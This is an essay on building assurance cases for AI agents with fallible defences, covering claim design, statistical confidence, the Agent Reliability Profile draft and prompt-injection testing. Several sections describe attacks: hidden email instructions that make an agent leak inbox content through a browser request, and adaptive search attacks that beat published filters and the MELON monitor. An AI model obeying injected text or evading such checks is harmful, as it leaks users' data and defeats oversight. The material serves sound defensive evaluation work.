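# Writing assurance arguments for AI agents whose defences can fail

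## What an assurance case is, and what changes when controls can fail

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment, and usually call them "safety cases" when the concern is physical harm. The reader, often a regulator or a senior manager, has to decide whether to let the system run and needs the argument in enough detail to find its weak points.

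*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Over that time, regulators moved from prescribing measures to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they met them, which suits technology that changes faster than rules can be updated. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

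Researchers now write assurance cases for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by repeatedly calling tools such as email, browsers or payment systems. For example, an agent asked to summarise every mention of an event in recent emails would search the mailbox, open the messages and save the summary to a file. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so an assurance case has to cover a specific deployment, meaning one agent as it is actually configured and run, including its model version, tools, permissions, controls, environment and owner.

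The main attack on such systems is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a stranger who sends an email with hidden text that directs the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in what it reads does not solve the problem, because the agent often needs such instructions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which changes the agent's behaviour just as an injection does.

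### A small argument

Suppose a company runs that email agent, and the company's mail gateway lets it write only to approved addresses. Part of the case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent passes no inbox content to anyone outside the approved list. |
| Argument step | The claim follows if no message avoids the gateway and the gateway rejects every unapproved recipient. |
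| Subclaim 1 | Every message the agent sends goes through the gateway. |
| Subclaim 2 | The gateway rejects every message with a recipient outside the list. |
| Sideclaim | The agent has no way to pass data out except by sending mail. |
| Evidence | Network settings (subclaim 1); gateway code and a log of test messages (subclaim 2); an inventory of the agent's tools and permissions (sideclaim). |

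A claim is a statement about the deployment that is either true or false. The argument step explains why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim, and the sideclaim is a condition that must hold for that step to be sound. In this example, I would expect an attacker to target the sideclaim. If the agent has a browser, hidden instructions can send it to a web address containing the stolen text. Both subclaims would still be true, but the claim would be false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates sideclaims from ordinary subclaims because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

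There is a second gap between the evidence and the claim it supports. A test log may show that the gateway rejected all 500 test messages to unapproved addresses, but the author needs to show that it rejects every such message. The author must give a reason for moving from the first statement to the second, perhaps that the code runs the same check on every recipient, including blind copies. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first statement the measured claim and the second the useful claim. Real cases contain many of these steps. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, estimates that testing alone requires dozens of items of supporting evidence.

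### Two notations, and Assurance 2.0

Authors usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, comes from the British firm Adelard and has only the three elements in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows an author to leave out the argument node where the reasoning is obvious, and to put definitions and scope inside the claim. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

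The extra symbols in GSN can matter. In the email case, an author using GSN could draw "no way out except mail" either as a further goal with its own support or as an assumption. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so an author who draws the claim that way is in effect admitting that nobody has checked it. Otherwise, the choice of notation matters little. The Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

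The Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020) keeps the CAE style of tree but is stricter about what goes into it. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the parent claim must be true. Where an author cannot make a step deductive, the gap stays visible and gets special attention. Evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. In the paper's example, testers had thoroughly validated a test oracle, the means by which they judge whether a result is correct, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation provides no evidence about the changed parts. Test results from an earlier version of an AI model have a similar limitation.

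Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters (specific reasons why a claim may be false or its support may fail), and finally quantify the remaining uncertainty. Quantifying it last makes sense because a probability attached to a broken argument is worthless.

### Controls that can fail

Deterministic controls, such as the mail gateway or a payment cap enforced in code, block a class of actions every time they work as built. Probabilistic controls stop only some failures. Examples include a classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions and training the model to disregard such instructions. Human review is also probabilistic. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users passively click through approval requests, which leaves an illusion of oversight.

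Deterministic controls keep the argument simple, but they block what a programmer can specify, which is rarely the same as the harm. A £500 cap stops every payment above that amount but lets smaller fraudulent payments through. An approved list blocks everyone who isn't on it, including a new customer waiting for a reply. Developers therefore add probabilistic controls to recover some usefulness, and the assurance case then has to rely on controls that sometimes fail.

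Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond the add-ons to the language model itself. A system's security rests on its trusted computing base, which an attacker must not be able to influence. In conventional systems that base is deterministic. For example, the no-execute bit is a hardware setting that stops a processor from running anything stored in a marked region of memory, whatever an attacker put there. In an agent, the language model becomes a central part of the base because it both reads untrusted material and composes the tool calls. But the model is probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different outputs, and the probability that the model follows a rule it was trained on depends on the input. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time.

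If a monitor correctly denied unauthorised access 99% of the time (an illustrative figure) and its failures were random, many organisations could accept the remaining 1%. Even then, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But the 99% rate applies to one mix of inputs, and an attacker chooses a different mix. His attempts also need not be independent. He can vary the wording, keep whatever gets further, and use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look benign but still cause a violation. Once he finds a wording that works, he can send it again.

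Engineers can prove that some conventional components will always enforce a policy, but nobody can prove this of a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider provable defences on such a base "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task", and recommend bringing in deterministic information from outside the model. This seems right about guarantees, but it doesn't rule out a sound case for an agent. It does mean that an author who relies on a classifier can't claim without qualification that it blocks prompt injection. The claim has to be about a rate, under attacks that the author describes, and whether that rate holds in use depends heavily on how closely the test attackers resemble the real ones.

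### Failure rate and confidence

The sentence "we are 90% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed" contains two different kinds of percentage. The 1% is a failure rate, meaning how often attacks on this deployment work. The 90% is the assessors' confidence, meaning how probable they think it is, given their evidence, that the rate is below 1%. The failure rate describes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and the confidence describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what we know about the world. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain in the first sense. If nobody has checked that the coin is fair, the number is uncertain in the second sense too.

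The failure rate and the level of confidence can change independently. A better classifier lowers the failure rate, while another week of testing may raise confidence without changing the agent.

The rate and the confidence also trade off against each other. Suppose testers make 230 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^230, or about 10%. On the usual statistical reasoning, the result therefore supports roughly 90% confidence that the rate is below 1%. It also supports about 99% confidence in a rate below 2%, and a little under 70% in a rate below 0.5%. An author who quotes the rate without the confidence can therefore make the same results look better by accepting a lower confidence and not stating it.

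Calculations like this have a long history in software reliability. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failure, which supports 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This assumes that testers recognise every failure and report no false ones, and that the tests occur with the same probabilities as demands in real use. Tests of a reactor's shutdown system can at least approximate those probabilities. For an agent under attack, the assumption is doubtful because attackers choose the demands, so assessors should be less confident than the calculation suggests.

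Some claims contain no rate. "The gateway rejects every unapproved recipient" is absolute, and the only number to attach to it is confidence that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this external use of probability from the internal kind, where a rate is part of the claim. Broadly, deterministic controls lead to absolute claims and probabilistic controls lead to claims about rates. Both kinds of claim need a confidence judgement, since a programmer can make mistakes in building even a deterministic gateway.

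Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out how much the remaining doubt matters in the worst case. Let *y* be the claimed limit on the failure rate and *x* the doubt, or one minus the confidence. An assessor who can say nothing more must allow for the system failing every time if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. With 10% doubt and a 1% limit, this is 10.9%, nearly all of it from the doubt. Tightening the limit tenfold, to 0.1%, only lowers the total to about 10.1%, while cutting the doubt to 1% and keeping the original limit lowers it to about 2%. The worst case is deliberately harsh, and few assessors would believe it of a deployment that had just survived 230 attacks. But it explains why Bloomfield and colleagues want to supplement the British rule that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable"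 with a requirement that assessors be as confident as reasonably practicable.

### Claiming no more than the evidence supports

In an honest assurance case, the conclusion is no stronger than the evidence supports, and the reader can see what could overturn it. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England is a good example of matching the conclusion to the evidence. In the early 1990s, its software-based protection system had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The assessors went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could justify a stronger reliability claim for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it at high confidence.

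Sometimes the honest claim is even weaker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its conclusion is only that, once the company has built the specified controls and the evidence has met its objectives, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy. That was enough for the decision at that point, which was whether to fund further work.

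Showing what could overturn a case partly means recording doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some will always remain, and ask that the people responsible know about them, examine them and consciously decide to live with them. For agents, it also means tracking change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that AI-mediated autonomous systems strain all three assumptions. It recommends tracking the events that would invalidate the argument. Two such events are easy to foresee in the email case. Someone could give the agent a browser, which would break the sideclaim, or change the gateway's code, in which case the old test log would no longer be evidence about the gateway in use.

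## Writing a claim about a deployment that can be tested

Suppose the company does give its email agent a browser, and adds a classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions. The old claim was that the agent passes no inbox content to anyone outside the approved list. Its sideclaim no longer holds, because the agent can now pass data out through web requests. The security team might instead claim that the agent is secure, but no test result could refute that. If a tester gets a message out, the team can reply that the attack was unrealistic, that the message was unimportant or that last week's update fixed the problem.

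In Assurance 2.0, the step from a general claim to a precise one is called "concretion". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put these steps near the top of the argument, so "the agent is secure" can stay as a heading while the rest of the argument supports a precise claim beneath it. Whoever writes the argument still has to justify the step, because a precise claim can leave out most of what readers understood by "secure".

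In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found that the criteria for what counts as acceptable were often vague.

### The parts of the claim

The claim starts with the exact configuration. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the non-profit benchmarking body MLCommons, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) want the record to cover the model version, tools, environment, owner, credentials, harness (the software around the model that runs its tool calls) and the time when the configuration was in force. If several agents work together, the record should also cover who may delegate what to whom. If a company rents its model, the vendor may update it without telling anyone, so the company can't say which system it tested unless the vendor offers a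 fixed version. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against presuming that evidence remains valid after a material change.

The claim then lists the actions the agent may take and the actions it may not. The email agent may read the inbox, fetch web pages and write to approved addresses. It may not create forwarding rules or change anyone's access. Both lists are necessary because, with only a list of permitted actions, people would argue about whether an unlisted action was forbidden or left out by mistake.

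The claim must name a harm that a tester can observe, such as "inbox content reaches someone outside the approved list", rather than "unacceptable risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest defining unacceptable risk with figures, such as more than an X% probability of losing over $Y billion. The claim's author must also decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. If the agent composes a web request containing stolen text and a filter stops it, the defences as a whole have worked but the attacker has fooled the model. This must be decided before testing, because testers who have seen the results can choose whichever answer suits them.

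The description of the attacker should cover what he can write to, what he knows, how often he can try and whether he sees the results. An outsider who can only send email is much weaker than one who can practise in private against a copy of the classifier, and is also weaker than a supplier whose documents the agent reads every day.

The period and volume of use matter because even a small success rate per attempt can make a leak likely over many attempts. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the company expected 300 independent attempts in a month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 78%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be under about 1.7 in 10,000. Testers would need roughly 13,500 attempts without a success to support a rate that low with 90% confidence.

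Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one per billion flight hours. Without other information, *n* hours of testing with no failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* hours with none, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Strong prior evidence about the design reduces the amount of testing needed, and so does claiming less at first. A new aircraft type initially needs assurance only for its first few months and its first few aeroplanes, and experience from those supports the next claim. An agent's owner can likewise limit the first claim to one month at low volume and then renew it. This works less well against attackers, who may wait until the agent handles something worth stealing.

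Somebody then has to choose the tolerated rate or loss. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves. The person accountable for the loss should set the number before testing starts, because a number set later will tend to be chosen to fit the results. Some authors avoid a number by claiming that the system is no worse than its predecessor. A test can refute that claim too, but Lee and colleagues found that authors who make it often don't say whether the predecessor was ever assured.

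The last part is a list of events that void the claim, such as a new tool or a new model version. Put together, the claim might read:

> During January 2027, fewer than five in 1,000 injection attempts by an outsider who can only send email will get inbox content to anyone outside the approved list. This claim applies while the agent is in configuration 14 and has received no more than 20,000 messages that month.

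Schedules would give the configuration, the two lists of actions and the voiding events. An owner who works out what this rate means over 300 attempts may well reject it, which is better than approving an agent because it is called "secure".

### Cannot happen, seldom happens, or cannot cost much

The example above is a rate claim. The same deployment could also support an absolute claim and a consequence claim.

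| Form | Example | What refutes it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The agent sends no email to an address outside the approved list. | One such email | A deterministic control, here the mail gateway |
| Rate | Fewer than five in 1,000 attempts by an outsider who can only send email leak inbox content. | Clearly more successes than that, in a test of stated size | Probabilistic controls, such as the classifier, model training or human review |
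| Consequence | No single session can expose more than 20 messages. | A session in which the agent obtains a 21st message | A deterministic limit on what a failure can reach, here a mailbox interface that stops at 20 |

Absolute claims are easy to refute, and they are hard to establish because no number of clean tests covers every case. Support for such a claim therefore has to come from how the control works. Hsu and colleagues apply this to the platforms on which banks now build their own agents. A platform's claim covers every session it hosts, so a single counterexample falsifies it. Hsu and colleagues want the software to make prohibited actions unavailable, not just against policy.

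Writers often use "cannot" where the evidence supports only "seldom". Lee and colleagues distinguish claims that rest on outside controls (for example, that a system can run only approved tools) from claims that rest on the model's own properties (for example, that it cannot start tasks without human instruction). They describe both as limits on capability. But if the model's compliance depends on training, the second claim is about how often it starts tasks without instruction, since nobody can prove that a language model will always follow a rule. A wrapper that refuses to start a task without a signed instruction would make it a claim about an outside control, and "cannot" might then be justified.

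A single successful attack is weak evidence against a rate claim. If the true rate were exactly five in 1,000, testers making 100 attempts would see at least one success about 39% of the time. Twelve successes in 1,000 attempts would be much stronger evidence, because that rate would produce 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The author should therefore state in advance how many attempts the testers will make and how many successes would be enough to reject the claim.

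The test result also needs careful wording. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if failures don't count against it. They replace "passed *N* tests" with *N* successive failure-free demands and no other failures. Otherwise, a team could keep running an unchanged agent until it passed *N* tests in a row, and report only those.

A consequence claim is useful because it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. If someone publishes an attack tomorrow that defeats the classifier every time, the limit of 20 messages per session still holds. The claim's weak point is the word "single", which is ambiguous. A payments agent with a cap of £500 per payment and a limit of 20 payments a day could lose £10,000 in a day, and £300,000 in a 30-day month if nobody noticed. One injected email might trigger all 600 payments, so the author has to say whether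 that counts as one failure or 600. Hsu and colleagues therefore list caps on value, volume and velocity together.

Such limits also apply only to what a program can count, such as the number of messages leaked, which doesn't measure how serious the leak is. Twenty leaked messages may be trivial, or they may include a draft merger agreement.

Rate and consequence claims are useful together. Suppose the payments agent faces 1,000 attempts a month, fewer than five in 1,000 succeed, and each success causes one payment of at most £500. The expected loss is then below £2,500 a month. If the rate claim is badly wrong, the caps still limit the month's loss to £300,000. An owner who can accept the first figure but not the second needs tighter caps or faster detection, because a better classifier would not lower the second figure.

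### Probability inside the claim or outside it

Assurance 2.0 lets an author either include a probability in the claim, as a rate, or keep the claim absolute and attach a separate degree of belief to it. The choice affects how the whole argument works.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when the probability is inside the claim, the evidence and lower claims carry probabilities too, and an author cites a specific theory for each step from one figure to the next. For instance, an author can use statistical testing theory to infer a failure rate from a run of clean tests. When the probability is outside the claim, assessors judge how strongly they believe each piece of evidence, then combine those judgements using general rules that are not specific to email or payments. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer the inside form where the purpose of the case is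 to support a figure. Writing the figure into the claim also directs effort towards changing the system or its argument until the figure holds.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a choice between a very strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. Their example, that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", could become a claim that the probability of harm above $X billion is no more than Z%. They leave the comparison to future work, but the worst-case formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose assessors are 80% confident that the email agent never leaks, and 95% confident that it leaks in fewer than 1% of attempts. In the worst case, the first judgement allows a 20% probability of a leak on the next attempt. The second allows just under 6%, even though its claim is weaker.

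Weakening a claim only helps if it raises confidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets the third of four safety integrity levels could, with some additional modelling and assumptions, become 99% confident that it is better than the second. For an agent, the gain may be small. If the main doubt is whether the test attackers resemble the real ones, relaxing the limit from 0.5% to 1% does little to remove that doubt.

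The two forms can also be combined, with the claim expressing chance in the world and the assessors' confidence in it reflecting gaps in their knowledge. This suits an agent whose defences sometimes fail, because the claim can give a success rate and the assessors can say how confident they are that the rate is right. They should also say which doubts their confidence covers. A confidence level calculated from a run of clean tests allows only for the limited number of attempts, so the assessors may need to argue separately that the testers would have recognised a leak.

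### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for claims about agents in banks and other financial firms. An Agent Reliability Profile claims that a deployment "functions reliably within its operating boundary", and four axes define the boundary. For a deployment *D*, the scope of the claim is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

where *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the operational design domain, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent. The full Profile, written *P*(*D*), combines this scope with the evidence *E*, a set of pass-or-fail floors *F*, the validity conditions *V* and a record *I* of the issuer, subject, method and signatures. It also carries one of three assurance levels, which grade the evidence.

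**Autonomy tiers** run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. Each tier also specifies who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. A T2 claim is false if approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, because the deployment then counts as T3, whatever its settings. A T4 claim fails if testers cut off a tool and the agent does not reach its promised safe state. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous, since a tested safe state may be a better fallback than an inattentive person.

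The term **operational design domain** comes from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to work. Here it covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Testers can falsify this part of the claim by taking the agent outside its domain and checking whether it carries on. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction to deal with margin calls.

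The draft defines twelve action classes, broadly ordered by how hard an action is to undo. The first cover reading and analysis, followed by drafting and contacting outsiders, and later ones include moving funds, changing access rights and creating other agents. An auditor can refute this part of the claim without running the agent, because the claim is false if the agent's credentials allow any action outside *A*⁺, even one it has never taken. Testers also have to examine the whole system, because several agents can combine to do something that none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one agent might retrieve data, a second build a transaction and a third submit it.

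**Control envelope.** The draft lists 55 controls, from refusal policies in the model to spending caps and network restrictions. The institution and its regulators decide which to use, and a Profile records the chosen controls and how the institution has configured them. The claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

Floors stop a good average from hiding a serious failure. One of the draft's floors for a coding agent that may propose code changes but not merge them is that it attempts no catastrophic action during the test run. One for an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime is that it invents no facts in a drafted report. A single violation fails the floor and blocks the Profile. But passing depends on how much testing is done, because an agent is much more likely to get through ten scenarios without a violation than 10,000. Hsu and colleagues leave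 the right number of repetitions as a research question.

Both example Profiles last for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The invalidation list sorts changes by whether they void the Profile, require partial retesting or have no effect on the claim. Changes that void the Profile usually include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, and a model or harness update that could alter tested behaviour. If an agent relies on a platform's own Profile, a breach of the platform's claim also voids the agent's Profile. An assessor can check whether a Profile has lapsed by comparing the running configuration with the recorded one. The list is inadequate if a change classed as having no effect alters the agent's behaviour.

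Under the draft's expiry rules, the claim ceases to hold when the agent operates outside any element of *S*(*D*). Read loosely, this would let an institution excuse a prohibited payment by saying that the Profile expired the moment the agent made it. The draft partly prevents this by including tests of whether agents notice the edge of their domain and stop. A claim's author can close the remaining gap by counting it as a failure when the agent leaves its domain, and as an expiry when the owner makes a change.

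### What the Profile leaves out

Hsu and colleagues place cybersecurity adequacy outside the Profile's scope, along with fairness, explainability, data governance and compliance. Their test plan includes hostile inputs and hidden instructions in outside material, so a Profile may still contain useful evidence about prompt injection. However, *S*(*D*) has no term for the attacker or a tolerated rate of successful attacks. The control envelope can show that a classifier is switched on, and the results may include how often it blocked prohibited actions, but the bounded claim doesn't commit the institution to any figure.

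For example, when hidden instructions send the email agent's browser to a web address containing stolen text, the agent appears only to be reading a page. The draft ranks reading lowest of its twelve action classes and marks its reversibility as not applicable, with a footnote that excludes data leaks through cyber vulnerabilities. A separate entry for data sensitivity raises the agent's recorded risk but does not describe the attack.

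The draft also lists only changes to the deployment as grounds for voiding the claim. A newly published injection technique can make last month's success rate obsolete without any change to the configuration.

The draft sets out several other weaknesses. A Profile describes a single moment, but agents drift over time. Test environments omit some of the complexity of production, and institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Firms with old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach. No one has yet shown that the vocabulary works, and the first stage of the proposed programme is to test whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words.

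An author writing a security case could keep the Profile's scope and also specify an attacker, a tolerated rate and a limit on loss. The invalidation list would also need to include outside events, such as a published attack that works on the same model or a successful attack on a similar agent elsewhere.

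## Measuring how often the defences fail

To support a claim that fewer than five in 1,000 injection attempts succeed, the company has to attack its own email agent and count the successes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on the agent, but also on who attacked, how often they tried and what the testers counted as a success. Researchers have measured rates of 2% and 96% for the same defence.

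### What goes into the rate

In each test scenario, the agent has an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's emails, and the attacker has a goal, such as getting one of those emails sent to an outside address. The attacker controls part of what the agent reads. In a static test, the testers replay a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, a person or a program revises the attack after each attempt, based on how the agent responded. Static tests are easy to run and repeatable, so a company can rerun one after every update to check that nothing has got worse.

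A failure rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an attacker with 100 tries will do better than an attacker with one. The form of each attempt also matters. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of frontier models, found that the models ranked differently when tested with single prompts than with longer conversations.

Testers also have to decide which attempts to count. An agent that never opens the malicious email hasn't resisted the attack, but testers could wrongly count it as having done so. Anthropic avoids this mistake in its browser tests of Claude Opus 5 by using only environments in which the agent always sees the attack. The tests are described in the model's system card (July 2026), the report on its testing that Anthropic published at release.

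A person or program must then judge whether each attempt succeeded. The most reliable judge is a program that checks the outcome, for example by looking for the stolen text in the outside mailbox. When success is open to interpretation, testers often use another language model, which can be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model to maximise an automatic score. In one test it learned to raise the score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked their attacks by hand.

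Missed successes are more dangerous for an assurance case than false alarms, because they make the measured rate too low. If the judge detects only 80% of leaks, a measured rate of 0.4% means a true rate of 0.5%. But a judge that wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless attempts is useless for checking a limit of 0.5%, unless a person reviews every report.

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, so testers should also measure how often it completes ordinary tasks. Another Anthropic test, of malicious coding requests from users themselves, shows the trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89%, but Sonnet 5 completed only 92% of the legitimate and dual-use requests, while Opus 5 completed nearly all of them.

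Suppose the email agent receives 20,000 messages in a month and 300 of them are attacks. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will block 197 of them. Staff who have to release those by hand may well make the classifier less strict, and the rate measured before the change will then describe a configuration that nobody uses.

Vendors' figures also apply only to the setup that was tested. The injection tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 include a fallback in which a classifier can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that runs Fable 5.1 without the fallback can't assume it would get the same result.

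### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The defences use four techniques: extra wording in the prompt, training on past attacks, separate models that filter inputs or outputs, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

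All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the most promising candidates and revises them. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- a method that calculates from the model's internals which words to change
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks
- a search in which a language model produces variations on earlier attempts
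- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that comes only with fixed attacks, two defences based on prompt wording had let through as few as 1% of attacks. The search attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the best filter failed 71% of the time.

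The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affected the success rate. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

Human competitors did better still, beating all 40 of their challenges. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, people collectively broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%. An automated adaptive test can therefore also make a defence look stronger than it is.

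Static tests mislead because developers design defences around known attacks, and sometimes train on them, while a real attacker can try others. A larger static test doesn't help. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 static jailbreak attempts against each of several frontier models, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. If the 50,000 attempts were independent, they would estimate the static success rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, but that rate doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

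The 90% figures also need careful interpretation, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, however much effort it took. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, showed them the filter's confidence score after each try. The attackers also kept refining their text against a task, so the figures don't mean that 95% of malicious emails would get through. An outsider who can only send email gets far less feedback, but if the agent uses a commercial model and an off-the-shelf filter, he can buy both and practise on them first.

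The study shows that the company can't infer a low failure rate from a good result on static tests, but it doesn't measure the company's own rate. According to the paper, an empirical test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence for the defence the harder the testers tried to break it.

### Figures for current agents

Anthropic cites the same study and reports both kinds of test. For the static test, it uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected from a public competition because they worked against several models.

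A single attack attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rise to 2.0% and 20.0%, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and 43.9% for the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. Anthropic does not treat the Gemini 3.1 Pro result as directly comparable because competitors developed the attacks against that model. The other models faced attacks designed for Gemini, so their scores probably look better than they would against new attacks designed for them.

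In the adaptive tests, the attacker gets many tries at each scenario. The figures below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone: successful attempts | Model alone: scenarios broken | With safeguards: successful attempts | With safeguards: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
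| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Quoting only the 0.56% for coding leaves out that the attacker eventually got through in about a third of the scenarios. The "adaptive" coding attacker learned on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. However, Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk detection each time they try.

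The same model can fail at very different rates in different settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are probably percentages of scenarios, not attempts.

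Opus 4.6 let through no attempts in the February coding test, but in the July test the newer Opus 4.8 let through 7% with extended thinking and 17% without. It is more likely that the test had become harder than that the model had become weaker, and Opus 4.6 might also have failed a harder test in February.

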